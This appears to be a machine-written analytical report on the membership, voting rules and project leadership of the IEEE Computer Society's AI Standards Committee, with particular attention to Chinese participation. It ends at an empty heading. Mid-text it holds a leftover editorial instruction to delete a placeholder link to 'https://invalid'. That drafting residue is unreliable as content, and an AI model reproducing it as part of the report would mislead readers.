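# Who takes part in the IEEE Computer Society's AI Standards Committee

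## What the committee is and who may take part

The Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC) oversees the writing of technical standards for AI within the IEEE, an international association of engineers incorporated in New York. A technical standard is a document in which interested parties agree on how to build, test, describe or manage something. It might specify how two devices exchange data or which steps an evaluation of a machine-learning model must include. IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires their use. Some laws and contracts do, which is one reason companies pay staff to help write the standards.

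The IEEE Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC) belongs to the IEEE Computer Society, one of the IEEE's specialist societies. It describes its field as the governance and practice of AI, with machine learning, algorithms and their data at the centre. The working groups below it write the standards. Above it, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) runs the standards work of the whole IEEE, and its Standards Board approves every new project and finished standard.

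The Standards Board accepted the committee's policies on 3 December 2020. On 28 January 2021, the IEEE Computer Society (2021) announced a one-hour online kick-off meeting for 22 February. Some of the projects now under C/AISC are older than the committee.

### From proposal to published standard

A project begins when a study group or an existing working group examines a proposal and drafts a project authorization request (PAR), which states what the standard will cover. Under IEEE SA's *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development for the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* (2020), more than half of those voting in that group must approve the draft. C/AISC then decides, by simple majority, whether to send it to the Standards Board.

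Members of C/AISC vote as individuals, and joining costs nothing. Someone who wants a vote has to attend two of the last four meetings, and online attendance counts. The committee's officers, its liaison representatives and the chairs of its working groups hold votes by virtue of their office and keep them however seldom they attend. Leading a working group therefore brings a say in which other projects go ahead. The chair of C/AISC, whom a Computer Society board appoints, in turn picks the first chair of each new working group. Quorums can be small, too. Once the committee has 50 voting members, a meeting needs only 26 of them, or a tenth of the total if that is more. With 26 present, 14 votes are enough to send a PAR forward. (These policies came up for their five-year renewal in December 2025, so details may have changed.)

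The Standards Board has 18 to 26 voting members, and IEEE SA's Board of Governors appoints nearly all of them. NesCom, a subcommittee of the Standards Board, reviews each PAR and makes a recommendation. An approved PAR lasts four years, and the Standards Board can extend it.

The working group drafts the standard. In an entity project, where the members are organisations, two-thirds of the votes cast must favour sending the draft to ballot. C/AISC must also agree, but its policies limit it to checking procedure at this stage. Its members can stop a project from starting, but as a committee they have no vote on what the standard requires.

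The ballot brings in a new electorate. IEEE SA invites everyone who has registered an interest, and people or organisations that never attended a working group meeting may join. The thresholds come from IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*:

- at least 75% of the balloting group must return a ballot, and abstentions must stay below 30% of the returns;
- at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve, and a "no" without a written objection does not count;
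- no interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group.

An entity ballot needs only five organisations. In a group of that size, four must return a ballot, and three approvals can be enough. To meet the one-third limit, all five must belong to different categories. But the categories describe a balloter's relation to the technology, not its country, so a group of organisations from a single country could satisfy the rule.

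Anyone may buy the draft and comment on it during a 60-day public review, but commenting does not give them a vote. The working group or a subgroup of it must answer the comments, and it recirculates the draft if it makes substantive changes. RevCom, a second subcommittee of the Standards Board, then examines the file. 75% of the Board members present must approve the standard before IEEE SA can publish it. By approving it, the Board certifies that the process was followed and that the ballot showed consensus.

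### Entity projects and individual projects

The committee must declare with the PAR whether organisations or individuals will vote in the ballot. The table compares the two kinds of project.

| | Entity project | Individual project |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Companies, universities, government agencies and other organisations | People, whoever employs them |
| How they act | On the organisation's instructions | On their own qualifications and experience |
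| Cost of joining the working group | IEEE SA entity membership, $4,200 to $16,000 a year, plus any fee the group charges | No membership fee, except for officers |
| Cost of voting in the ballot | Included in entity membership | IEEE SA membership, $68 a year for IEEE members and $306 for others, or a fee per ballot |
| Gaining a working group vote | Attend the group's first meeting, or later two of the last four, and ask | Attend the first meeting and ask; later joiners follow the group's own rules |
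| Losing it | Attend fewer than two of the last four meetings, or miss two of the last three letter ballots | Under the group's own rules |
| Minimum size | Three voting organisations; five in the ballot | About ten people in the ballot |

The attendance rules for entities come from IEEE SA's *Policies and Procedures for Artificial Intelligence Working Groups* (2021), which C/AISC's entity groups share. The dues come from the *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual*. Universities, nonprofits, government agencies and companies with revenue under $5 million pay the lowest entity rate, and companies with revenue above $500 million pay the highest. An organisation that has not paid may watch entity meetings, and may speak if the chair agrees, but it receives no drafts and cannot vote.

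In an entity project, each organisation has one vote, however many of its employees take part. A company names one representative, and its other employees can attend as alternates, one of whom votes when the representative cannot. Ballots follow the same rule, which IEEE SA calls the "one-entity, one-vote" principle. A company cannot gain extra votes by enrolling its subsidiaries, because a group of companies under common control is entitled to a single membership. Control means owning more than half of a company or being able to appoint more than half of its board, so a firm in which the company holds 40% would normally count as separate. Each representative must also declare that the organisation is not knowingly paying for anyone else's participation in order to sway the vote. The one small exception to the one-vote rule is that a member may also cast up to two proxy votes for absent organisations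 at a given meeting.

In an individual project, the same five employees can have five votes. Each earns a working group vote separately and can join the ballot. This would cost the five a total of $340 a year if they already belong to the IEEE. Their employer may not have to pay that, because the top tier of entity membership includes ten individual memberships. All five could also sit on C/AISC.

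IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* require every participant to declare an affiliation with their employer and with anyone else who pays for or requests their participation. Anyone who conceals an affiliation can lose the right to take part. But participants enter their own affiliations in an online profile when they sign up, and IEEE SA relies largely on chairs and other participants to notice false declarations.

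People disagree about which kind of project leaves more room for outside influence. NEETRAC, a consortium of North American electric utilities and their suppliers, prefers the individual method. It argued in T&D World's *NEETRAC Examines Implications of IEEE Entity Standards for North American Utilities* (2026) that individual projects rely on independent engineers who have the public good in mind, while entity projects exist to promote their members' interests. Its evidence comes from power-line standards, where Chinese organisations have started most of the entity projects. An IEEE subcommittee of individual engineers submitted 194 objections to one entity standard for overhead lines, which IEEE SA published anyway in 2019. On another, the engineers and NEETRAC's members submitted 79 comments, and the other balloters submitted only one. NEETRAC's members have their own stake in North American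 practice, and the number of comments is weak evidence of whether the comments were right. But the figures suggest that an entity standard can pass with very little scrutiny from the organisations entitled to vote on it.

The other half of NEETRAC's argument is weaker, because most engineers in individual projects have employers, and the IEEE needs a rule for when they vote as their employers wish.

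### The dominance rule

That rule forbids dominance, which the bylaws describe as using superior leverage, strength or representation to prevent fair consideration of other views or to hinder the work. It applies to people, organisations and interest categories, in both individual and entity projects. The default remedy is to count the dominating party's votes as one, so five colleagues who dominated an individual project would share a single vote, as they would in an entity project.

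IEEE SA's *Dominance FAQs* list the warning signs of dominance: participants vote after watching how a "leader" votes, or enter the room late to vote on something they have not heard debated; a proposal suddenly gains support without any new technical argument; or a large share of the voters have the same affiliation. None of these is proof, and a company can send many engineers to a working group without breaking the rule. C/AISC must watch for dominance and report it, but only the Standards Board can decide that it exists. Like the ballot categories, the definition of dominance does not mention nationality, so several companies from one country may vote alike as long as other participants get a fair hearing.

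The best-documented finding of dominance comes from Wi-Fi. In June 2016 Graham Smith, an engineer working on the 802.11ax standard, complained that a private group of companies called DensiFi was deciding matters before the official meetings. The working group's vice-chair led the inquiry (IEEE 802.11, 2016), and the parent committee notified the Standards Board that ["evidence of dominance exists"](https://invalid).

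That notice, IEEE 802's *Evidence of dominance notification from the 802 LMSC Sponsor*, also reported that, as a corrective action, the chair would count everyone affiliated with DensiFi's members as a single vote. Smith (2017), in *Appellants' Appeal Brief*, filed jointly with Ericsson and InterDigital, put the membership at 18 companies, including Intel, Apple, Qualcomm and Huawei. According to the brief, the remedy lasted only weeks, because the companies declared by 16 December that they had left DensiFi and so regained their full votes in time for the ballot on the first complete draft. The brief is one side's case, but IEEE 802 (2017) confirms that the Board's appeal officers rejected the appeal while still allowing requests for further action. American, Asian and European companies had acted together in an individual project, and the finding of dominance did not reverse the decisions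 they had already won.

### Whether Huawei may take part

Huawei's participation raises a separate legal question because the IEEE is subject to US law. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the parties on it. The list is unrelated to the IEEE's entity projects. The restrictions cover technology as well as goods, so they could apply to the technical information that engineers routinely exchange when they write a standard together.

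The IEEE first barred Huawei employees from peer-reviewing papers for its journals, then dropped the ban within days. The FAQs that IEEE (2019) issued on 2 June, replacing a version of 24 May, allow them to review and edit. IEEE SA had already settled its position on standards in its *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual*, issued on 23 May to replace statements made since the day before. Under it, listed companies may attend public sessions, propose technology, become members and vote. They may also join leadership meetings about governance, but not closed technical discussions.

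The reasoning is based on an exemption in the export rules for information released at meetings open to the interested public. According to the FAQs, a meeting can qualify even if participants must meet membership criteria, provided that charges reasonably reflect costs and that all interested and technically qualified people can attend and take notes. Restrictions also depend on the kind of project. An employee of an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company faces no restriction in an individual project, but in an entity project the IEEE treats the same person as working for the listed parent, since the parent could take over the subsidiary's membership and direct its vote.

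Many American companies were less sure of the law. ITPro reported that some of their engineers stopped engaging with Huawei, and six US senators warned that Huawei was well placed to fill the gaps they left. In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that let US companies share technology in standards bodies where Huawei took part, if those bodies met a federal test of openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. IEEE SA's procedures include provisions on all five. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove, in *Department of Commerce Announces Safe Harbor for Huawei Participation in Standards Development* (2020), welcomed the clarity but thought the test was too broad, because only its transparency requirements were relevant to whether technology was public. The Commerce Department widened the rule in 2022 to cover every party on the Entity List and revised it again in 2024.

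Huawei staff take part in C/AISC. A June 2026 copy of the committee's membership list includes a member who declares Huawei as an affiliation.

(Correction: the link on the words "evidence of dominance exists" is an error and leads to no real page. Delete the link and keep the words, which come from the IEEE 802 notification named directly after them.)

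## Who sits on the committee

The June 2026 copy of the membership list on IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* page gives only names and affiliations. Of the 82 people listed, 65 name an organisation, 14 declare "Self" and three leave the affiliation blank. The table sorts the 65 by their organisation's type and home country.

| | Companies | Universities | Government and research institutes | Non-profits | Total |
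|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 24 |
| Mainland China | 12 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Macao | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Europe | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Latin America | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rest of Asia and Australia | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 26 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 65 |

Some entries could be assigned to a different country. Lenovo has headquarters in both Beijing and North Carolina, and without its two members the Chinese total would be 15. Fujitsu Australia counts as Australian here, although its parent is Japanese. "CoDallas, TX" presumably means the City of Dallas. A few small firms give no country, so the American total may be off by one or two.

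Alibaba has three members, more than any other organisation. Huawei and Lenovo have two each. The other five Chinese companies have one each: the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the appliance maker Midea, the carmaker Changan and the software supplier AsiaInfo. Sichuan University has two members, and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Lab have one each. Outside China, only Arizona State University has more than one member.

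Academics are the largest American group, but a quarter of the American members work for organisations with close ties to defence. Lockheed Martin and L3Harris are arms contractors, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designs nuclear weapons. MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute run research centres funded by the US government. The chipmaker NVIDIA has one member.

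The European and Latin American members are also mostly academics, from Britain, Spain, Sweden, Colombia and Mexico. Few members come from civil society. The clearest example is the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on the legal freedoms of campaigners and charities.

### The officers

IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* page named three officers in November 2026. None of them declares a Chinese organisation on the membership list:

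- Richard Tong, the chair, declares Carnegie Learning, an American education software company.
- Jeanine DeFalco, the vice-chair, declares the University of New Haven in Connecticut.
- Randy Soper, the secretary, declares "Self".

Christy Bahn, the programme manager, works for IEEE SA and is not on the list.

The chair appoints the other officers for one-year terms, and they stay in office until their successors take over. Under the committee's 2020 policies, the chair can also let members who have missed too many meetings keep their status, for reasons such as illness or outstanding contributions. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree to remove an officer, and removing the chair also requires the agreement of the Computer Society's standards board.

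Tong has been an officer since the committee's first meeting, but under a different affiliation. IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee Meeting Draft Minutes* (2021) record that the chair, Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham, named Tong vice-chair at that meeting. Tong's declared affiliation was then Squirrel AI Learning, an education company based in Shanghai. Two of the other 92 people on the attendance list, including Robby Robson, declared the same affiliation.

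Tong proposed five of the meeting's six motions, and Robson proposed the sixth, which Tong seconded. Most were routine motions that someone has to propose, such as approving the agenda, and five of the six passed without objection. But two people from one company proposed everything the committee decided that day, which readers could not have learned from a count of members.

### What the list leaves out

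The committee's policies allow the public list to contain only names and affiliations, so it includes both voting and nonvoting members without distinguishing them. IEEE SA records voting status in a separate roster, which it releases only if everyone on it agrees in writing.

The list also seems to be incomplete. It should name every working group chair, since they all have votes on C/AISC, but at least four are missing:

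- Marina Cortes, chair of the group for P3395, on safeguards for the behaviour of AI models, according to IEEE SA's project record;
- Michael Simpson, whom IEEE SA names as chair of the group writing guidance on child safety in generative AI;
- Dong Sun, who according to IEEE SA chairs the group defining levels of AI capability;
- Nikolay Tsanov, chair of the group for P3123, IEEE SA's *Standard for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Terminology*.

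Other chairs are on the list, including Qing An of Alibaba, who leads IEEE SA's project on managing the risks of generative AI. Some of the four who are missing may have become chairs after June 2026, but three of their projects date from 2023 and 2024, so it is more likely that nobody has kept the list up to date. Including the missing chairs could raise or lower the Chinese share.

People who declare "Self" as their affiliation may still have an employer. IEEE SA's *Disclosures of Affiliation* allows people who take part in their own time to give themselves as their affiliation and name their employer separately. Minutes of standards meetings should include both, but the public list has only the affiliation. At least three of the 14 people who declare "Self" named an organisation in 2021, including Ricardo Abuchaim, who declared the Brazilian federal government's legal office. Each of the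 three may have changed jobs or may now be taking part privately, but the list doesn't show which.

Consultants' affiliations are also hard to check. IEEE SA expects a consultant to declare any client who supports the work, and to list the consultancy itself only as an employer. A few people on the list declare what look like their own consultancies. This is correct unless a client is paying them to take part, in which case they should name the client instead, but outsiders cannot tell whether one is. Participants also do not have to name a parent company, although IEEE SA may ask for it when it investigates dominance.

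The figures here group people by affiliation, so Tong's move from Squirrel AI to Carnegie Learning shifts one person from the Chinese count to the American one. Affiliation is a better guide than surname, which is no evidence of nationality, still less of whose interests someone represents. A count by surname would have missed Robson, who declared an affiliation with a Chinese company in 2021, and would have wrongly counted people who work for American universities as Chinese participants.

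### The companies that are missing

Nobody on the list declares an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta, and nobody at the first meeting in 2021 did either. Several Chinese organisations that build large AI models do have members, including Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Lab.

The prominent Chinese companies Baidu, WeBank (an online bank) and Ping An (an insurer) also have no listed members, although all three take part in working groups. Someone from WeBank did attend the 2021 meeting.

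The list has gaps, but the absence of the five Western developers suggests that they have no declared employees helping to decide which AI projects C/AISC sends forward. Joining is free, so cost is unlikely to be the reason. The companies have presumably decided that the committee is not worth their engineers' time, but none of them appears to have explained its choice.

The absent companies may still be involved in the committee's standards, since a company can join a working group or a ballot without sending anyone to C/AISC. An employee could also be on the list as "Self".

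In May 2024, at least two of the five companies had senior people in a different AI standards forum. INCITS's *AI* committee, which represents the United States in the international AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, had a vice-chair from Google and an international representative from Microsoft. None of the INCITS committee's officers came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, though those companies may have had ordinary members.

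The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that one of Baidu's managers had joined a 41-member national committee on AI standards in China. That does not explain why Baidu has no seat on C/AISC, because Alibaba, Huawei, Changan, China Mobile and China Telecom also have people on the national committee and are all in C/AISC.

### How large the Chinese share is

Chinese organisations account for about a fifth of all members and nearly half of those who work for companies. The table gives four versions of this share and compares each with the 2021 attendance list.

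| Chinese share of | February 2021 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 12 of 93 (13%) | 17 of 82 (21%) |
| Members who name an organisation | 12 of 73 (16%) | 17 of 65 (26%) |
| Members from companies | 8 of 31 (26%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Companies, each counted once | 4 of 26 (15%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The first version is the closest to a share of votes, but it counts everyone who declares "Self" or nothing as not Chinese. The second leaves those people out, which assumes that they resemble everyone else. The third is the one to use for finding out which companies put staff time into the committee, but it omits the academics who make up much of the membership. Someone could quote 46% to argue that China dominates the committee, or 21% from the same list to dismiss the worry.

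All four shares rose between 2021 and 2026, only partly because more Chinese members joined. The number of members from Chinese companies grew from eight to 12, while the number from all other companies fell from 23 to 14. Intel, which had two people at the first meeting, has none on the 2026 list. Departures raised the Chinese share of company members about as much as arrivals did. If the other companies had kept their 23 members, that share would have reached 34% instead of 46%.

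Turnover was high. Only 33 people are on both lists, and just two of them, both academics, declare a Chinese organisation in 2026. All 12 Chinese company members are new since 2021, even those from Huawei and China Telecom, which had sent other people to the first meeting. This suggests that the companies treat the seats as their own and fill them with whoever holds the relevant job, though two lists are limited evidence.

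The 2021 list also differs in kind from the 2026 one, because everyone who joined the first call became a voting member unless they asked not to be. It therefore includes people who were just curious and never came back, whom the attendance rules should have removed by 2026. The first call began at 10 p.m. in Beijing, which may have kept some Chinese participants away. The Chinese share probably did rise, but these figures are a poor measure of how much.

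At a meeting with the smallest permitted attendance, 14 votes are enough to send a PAR forward, so the 17 members could carry one if all of them could vote and voted together. The same is true of the 24 Americans. There is little evidence on whether either group votes as a bloc. At the first meeting, the only motion that was not unanimous concerned a project on edge computing, which means processing data close to where it is produced. The draft minutes leave the vote count blank, recording the result as "XX Approve – XX Disapprove".

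### The subcommittee for large models

For standards on large AI models, a smaller group may matter more than the full committee. An August 2026 copy of IEEE's *Generative AI and Foundation Model Subcommittee* page lists 20 members, who are responsible for coordinating all of C/AISC's work on such models, including language models, their data and their security. C/AISC may let a subcommittee of this kind approve PARs, submit them to the Standards Board and send finished drafts to ballot, but C/AISC remains responsible for overseeing the subcommittee's work.

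Two of the subcommittee's three officers, chair Amy Jiang and secretary Jianong Li, are from Shanghai AI Lab. The vice-chair, Boon Chong Ang, is from Intel. The chair appoints the members, eight of whom declare affiliations with Chinese organisations. That is 40% of the group, about twice the Chinese share of the full committee. Alibaba, Lenovo and Shanghai AI Lab have two members each, and SenseTime, an AI company, and Haier, an appliance maker, have one each.

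The page has its own errors. It misspells Lenovo as "Levono" and lists Edwin Puertas as "Self", where the main list gives a Colombian university. It also gives Robson's affiliation as Apple, a company with nobody on the main list. Even allowing for these errors, the group differs greatly from the full committee. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta are also missing from this group, which coordinates standards for the kind of model they build.

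## Who leads the projects and working groups

IEEE's *Active PARs* page listed 73 active C/AISC projects in October 2026, 48 of them entity projects and 25 individual projects. A separate IEEE list shows 28 published standards from the committee, nine dated 2025 and six dated 2026, but doesn't show which were entity projects and which were individual. Seven more drafts were on RevCom's agenda for September or October, so the 2026 figure will probably rise.

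An IEEE "standard" sets requirements, a "recommended practice" describes a preferred approach, and a "guide" presents options without recommending one. Twenty of the 73 active projects are for guides or recommended practices.

### What the projects cover

IEEE does not sort the projects by subject, so the groups in this table involve some judgement.

| Subject | Entity projects | Individual projects | Published standards |
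|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Other industries and scientific research | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Training, deploying and running models | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Privacy, security and robustness | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Ethics, safety and risk | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Models, agents and generated content in general | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| All | 48 | 25 | 28 |

Most projects on industrial subjects are entity projects. These include all eight projects on electric power and 11 of the 16 for other industries, which range from smart homes and cars to poultry farming. The five exceptions cover education, textiles, food waste in schools, manufacturing and a dental device for sleep apnoea.

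In ethics and safety, by contrast, individual projects outnumber entity projects seven to one. The individual projects cover safeguards for the behaviour of AI models (P3395), AI risk and trustworthiness (P3396), child safety (P3462), fair decisions (P3591) and ethics oversight (P7999 and its two parts). The entity project, P3511, covers managing the risks of generative AI. It overlaps with P3396, so organisations and individuals are drafting separate documents on AI risk under the same committee.

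A few projects could go in a different row. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models for Computer Vision* (P3157) is an entity project that counts here as security but could reasonably count as safety. The same goes for P7018, an individual project on the security and trustworthiness of generative models. If both moved to the ethics and safety row, eight of its ten projects would still be individual ones.

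Cost is a likely reason for the split. A company can justify the entity membership fee more easily for a standard about its own products than a group of academics can for one about ethics. P3395 fits this explanation. Its chair and nine others describe themselves as volunteers in *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the issues they think AI standards should address.

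Projects on similar subjects can still be of different types. Gang Chen chairs both IEEE's *Standard for Performance Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence for Database Management Systems* (P3497), which covers ordinary databases, and IEEE SA's P3711, which covers video databases. Their descriptions are nearly identical, but P3497 is an entity project and P3711 is an individual one.

Half of the general projects are individual ones, including P3419 on evaluating large language models, P3394 on how AI agents communicate, and P3709 on a technical framework for agents. All three subjects matter commercially, and a company's employees can each have a vote on these projects. They are probably more relevant to concerns about corporate influence than the projects on poultry or power lines.

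Neither type seems to move faster overall. About three-quarters of the projects of each type are still at the drafting stage. Individual projects of either type vary a lot in how long they take. The Standards Board authorised a smart home standard in March 2025 and approved the finished text less than 11 months later, according to IEEE (2026). It authorised IEEE's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques* (P3395) in September 2023, and the group was still drafting three years later. But IEEE's *Recommended Practice on Distributed Training and Inference for Large-scale Deep Learning Models*, an entity project, began in February 2022 and is also still being drafted.

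### Similar projects in other committees

Many IEEE committees work on AI, so their projects are easily mistaken for C/AISC's. IEEE 2941, on representing and compressing AI models, belongs to the Data Compression Standards Committee, according to the working group's page on IEEE's site. IEEE SA lists P3904, on software for running large models, under the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society. That society also runs P2976, on explainable AI, a subject C/AISC covers in its own guide, IEEE 2894.

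Some C/AISC projects closely resemble projects in other IEEE societies. C/AISC's P3551 covers evaluating language models on devices in the power industry, while IEEE SA's P3702, under the Computational Intelligence Society, covers evaluating language models across that industry. C/AISC's guide to large financial risk models, 3410, has a counterpart in IEEE 3826, from the Consumer Technology Society.

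C/AISC does only part of IEEE's work on AI. Galpin (2026), in *The IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter*, listed 12 new projects across the Computer Society, only two of them C/AISC's. At least four of the others were entity projects on AI, covering scientific research and manufacturing. Eight of the 12 were entity projects, almost the same proportion as in C/AISC, so its reliance on them does not look unusual within the society.

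### Who the chairs work for

IEEE SA publishes a record for each project and standard. It names the chair of the working group but not the chair's employer. A check of 41 of the 101 (14 published standards and 27 active projects) found 33 different chairs. For nine of them, who lead 12 of the 41, there is good evidence of an employer:

- Qing An of Alibaba chairs the group behind IEEE 3129 and 3168, on the robustness of image and language services, and IEEE SA's P3511, on generative AI risk.
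- Xiaoqi Cao of Huawei chairs P3157, on vulnerability tests.
- Waner Wang of Huawei chairs IEEE SA's P3193, on applying large pre-trained models.
- Hongzhi Tao of Lenovo chairs the group behind a standard for AI dialogue systems, which IEEE (2025) published as 3128, and IEEE SA's P3540, on AI personal computers.
- Jianing Chen of China Telecom chairs IEEE's *Guide for Framework for Data Contribution Evaluation in Federated Machine Learning* (P3338).
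- Qiang Yang and Lixin Fan, both then at WeBank, led IEEE 3652.1 and 2894.
- Jeanine DeFalco of the University of New Haven, C/AISC's vice-chair, chairs IEEE P3396, on AI risk.
- Marina Cortês of the University of Lisbon chairs P3395.

Most of these employers come from IEEE's June 2026 membership list. Working group chairs hold votes on C/AISC, so a name that appears on both that list and a project record very probably belongs to one person. Some chairs may have had a different job when their group wrote its standard.

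Ten of the 12 projects whose chair's employer is known have a chair from a Chinese company, so Chinese companies lead or led at least 10 of the 41 projects on record. Their share of the committee's work as a whole may be different, because employers are easiest to find for chairs who sit on C/AISC or appear in the press, and the 41 records are not a random sample.

The true number is probably higher than ten. Bowen Zhou, Dahua Lin and Lei Bai, who chair groups on embodied AI, large-model evaluation and scientific agents, share their names with prominent researchers at Shanghai AI Lab. The groups' subjects also match those researchers' work, but the project records list no employer, so the ten do not include them.

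Other chairs' affiliations are harder to identify. Hui Jiang leads the groups for a face recognition standard, which IEEE (2023) published as 2945, and for IEEE's *Standard for Smart Power Data Query Model and System* (P3942). C/AISC's membership list includes Jiang but gives no affiliation. An IEEE record also lists Jiang as chair of P3375, on AI chips, but that project is no longer on the active list and is not among the published standards.

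The missing information matters most for the electric power projects. NEETRAC found that Chinese organisations had started most of the entity projects on power lines, and C/AISC's eight power projects may follow the same pattern. But the chairs of the three projects checked, Jiang, Peng Li and Ying Lin, have no stated employer, and their names alone are not evidence that a Chinese grid company is behind the work.

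The membership list includes only seven of the 25 people who chair the active projects checked. Tyler Jaynes, who leads two of the ethics oversight projects, is not listed but may belong to C/AISC's partner committee.

### WeBank's two guides

WeBank, an online bank based in Shenzhen, led two of the earliest projects now under C/AISC. The first covers federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

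*An Introduction to the Federated Learning Standard* (Zhang and Mao, 2021) explains federated learning using the example of a phone keyboard that predicts emoji. A server sends the current model to some of the phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns only the new parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The server combines these into an updated model, sends it to another set of phones and repeats the process. The original data stays on the phones, although an attacker can sometimes infer parts of it from the parameters.

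Google proposed federated learning for devices like these, and researchers later extended it to organisations. A bank and an online shop, for example, may share many customers but hold different information about them. Federated learning lets them train a model together even if privacy law stops them from exchanging records. This is clearly useful to an online lender such as WeBank.

The Standards Board authorised the project in December 2018 and approved the guide in September 2020. The IEEE published it as IEEE 3652.1, which names Qiang Yang as chair (IEEE, 2021). Yang was then WeBank's chief AI officer and a professor in Hong Kong. The approval came ten weeks before the Standards Board accepted C/AISC's policies, so the guide shows what WeBank could achieve at the IEEE but little about how C/AISC works. The guide also predates P3395's working group, which started in 2023, so Cortês and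 colleagues are mistaken when they call that group the IEEE's first on AI standards.

The guide divides the participants in a federated system into data owners, training coordinators, model users and auditors. It proposes measures of privacy and security, accuracy, computing efficiency and economic viability, and sets different levels of protection for different uses. According to Zhang and Mao, a health application should withstand three defined types of attack on the model.

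In June 2021, IEEE released a white paper to explain the technology to lawmakers, officials and managers, and suggested that it could serve as a basis for laws and certification (IEEE, 2021). Zhang and Mao credit it to Q. Yang, L. Fan, R. Tong and A. Lv. Yang and Fan are the WeBank chairs. R. Tong is presumably Richard Tong, now the chair of C/AISC, who had declared an affiliation with Squirrel AI in February 2021.

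WeBank's second project was a guide to explainable AI, which aims to let people understand why a model produced a result. Banks have a practical interest in this because customers and regulators may ask why a model rejected a loan. *Project to set standard on Explainable AI approved* (Cheng, 2020), published by the state-owned China Daily, reported that WeBank organised the working group's first meeting on 24 July 2020 and that 21 organisations joined the group. The group elected Lixin Fan, a principal scientist at WeBank, as chair. Chen Yixing, from the fund management company China Asset Management, became vice-chair.

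The project produced a guide, which IEEE (2024) lists as IEEE 2894. It defines explainable AI, sorts the methods by type and use, and covers how to evaluate their performance. Because it is a guide, it does not require anyone to make a model explainable. Cheng had described the project more ambitiously when the group had met only once, calling it the first industry standard to solve the "black box" problem.

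It is unclear how international either group was. Cheng named six of the 21 organisations at the first meeting, and all six were Chinese: China Asset Management, the online retailer JD, Tencent, Huawei, Squirrel AI and the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. The others may have included Western ones. The free online records name only the chair and identify no Western member of either group. IEEE standards normally list the working group's members and balloters in their opening pages, so the full text of each guide should settle the question.

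Federated learning has since become one of C/AISC's main subjects, with four published documents and two active projects. WeBank's role in the later ones is uncertain. Zuping Wu, whose employer is not listed in the records, chairs three of them. IEEE (2024) published one, a recommended practice on privacy and security, as 2986, and IEEE (2024) published another, a guide to trustworthy systems, as 3187. The third, IEEE SA's P3427, is an active project on software agents. China Telecom's Chen leads the other active project, P3338, on measuring how much each party's data contributes to the shared model.

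### Ant Group, Baidu, Ping An and the telecoms operators

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, has some connection with IEEE 2830, a standard for another way to train a model with other people's data. The parties send encrypted data to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the computer. IEEE (2021) names Kepeng Li as chair but gives no employer. The evidence for Ant Group's involvement is a post in which AntTech, the company's technology account, says the company contributed to the standard. AntTech does not say that Ant Group led the work, and it dates the standard to 2022 instead of 2021.

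The same post calls IEEE 2952, which covers secure computing with similar hardware, a milestone for Ant Group. IEEE (2023) lists that standard under the Consumer Technology Society, so it doesn't show that Ant Group has a role in C/AISC. Alibaba's projects don't show this either, because Alibaba owns about a third of Ant Group, too little for IEEE SA to treat the two as one member.

None of the 41 records connects a chair to Baidu or Ping An, though both companies are large enough to be plausible leaders. The records therefore don't show either company playing a role like WeBank's, but they don't rule it out, because 24 of the chairs have no known employer. The records also don't show which companies have joined as ordinary members.

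China Telecom is the only telecoms operator with an identifiable chair, for P3338. China Mobile has a member on C/AISC who chairs none of the projects checked. Nobody on the membership list declares an affiliation with China Unicom, the third large operator, and none of the identified chairs works for it.

### What leading a project means

In an entity project, the chair's employer has only one vote, and the other members and balloters can reject the draft. Alibaba's leadership of P3511 therefore does not make the draft Alibaba's policy on AI risk, just as P3395 will not be a University of Lisbon standard.

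A chair still has some influence from running the meetings and having a vote on C/AISC. The company that provides the chair has often also proposed the project, as WeBank did with explainable AI, and the proposal determines what the standard will cover.

IEEE 3652.1 offers more direct evidence that a chair's ideas can end up in the text. The guide has a category called federated transfer learning, for organisations whose customers and types of data barely overlap. Zhang and Mao trace that idea to a 2019 paper whose first author was Yang, the chair. Other members may also have wanted the category, since researchers already knew it, but the link between Yang's own research and the guide is much stronger evidence of his influence than his job at WeBank.

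## What Chinese participation means for competition over AI standards

The clearest link between C/AISC's work and China's national standards programme is IEEE 2937, on measuring the performance of AI servers, the computers that train and run AI models. A benchmark, or standard test, sets the jobs every server must do and the results to measure, such as running time and energy use. Those choices can favour one manufacturer's design over another's, so server and chip companies have good reason to help make them.

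### From a Chinese standard to an IEEE one

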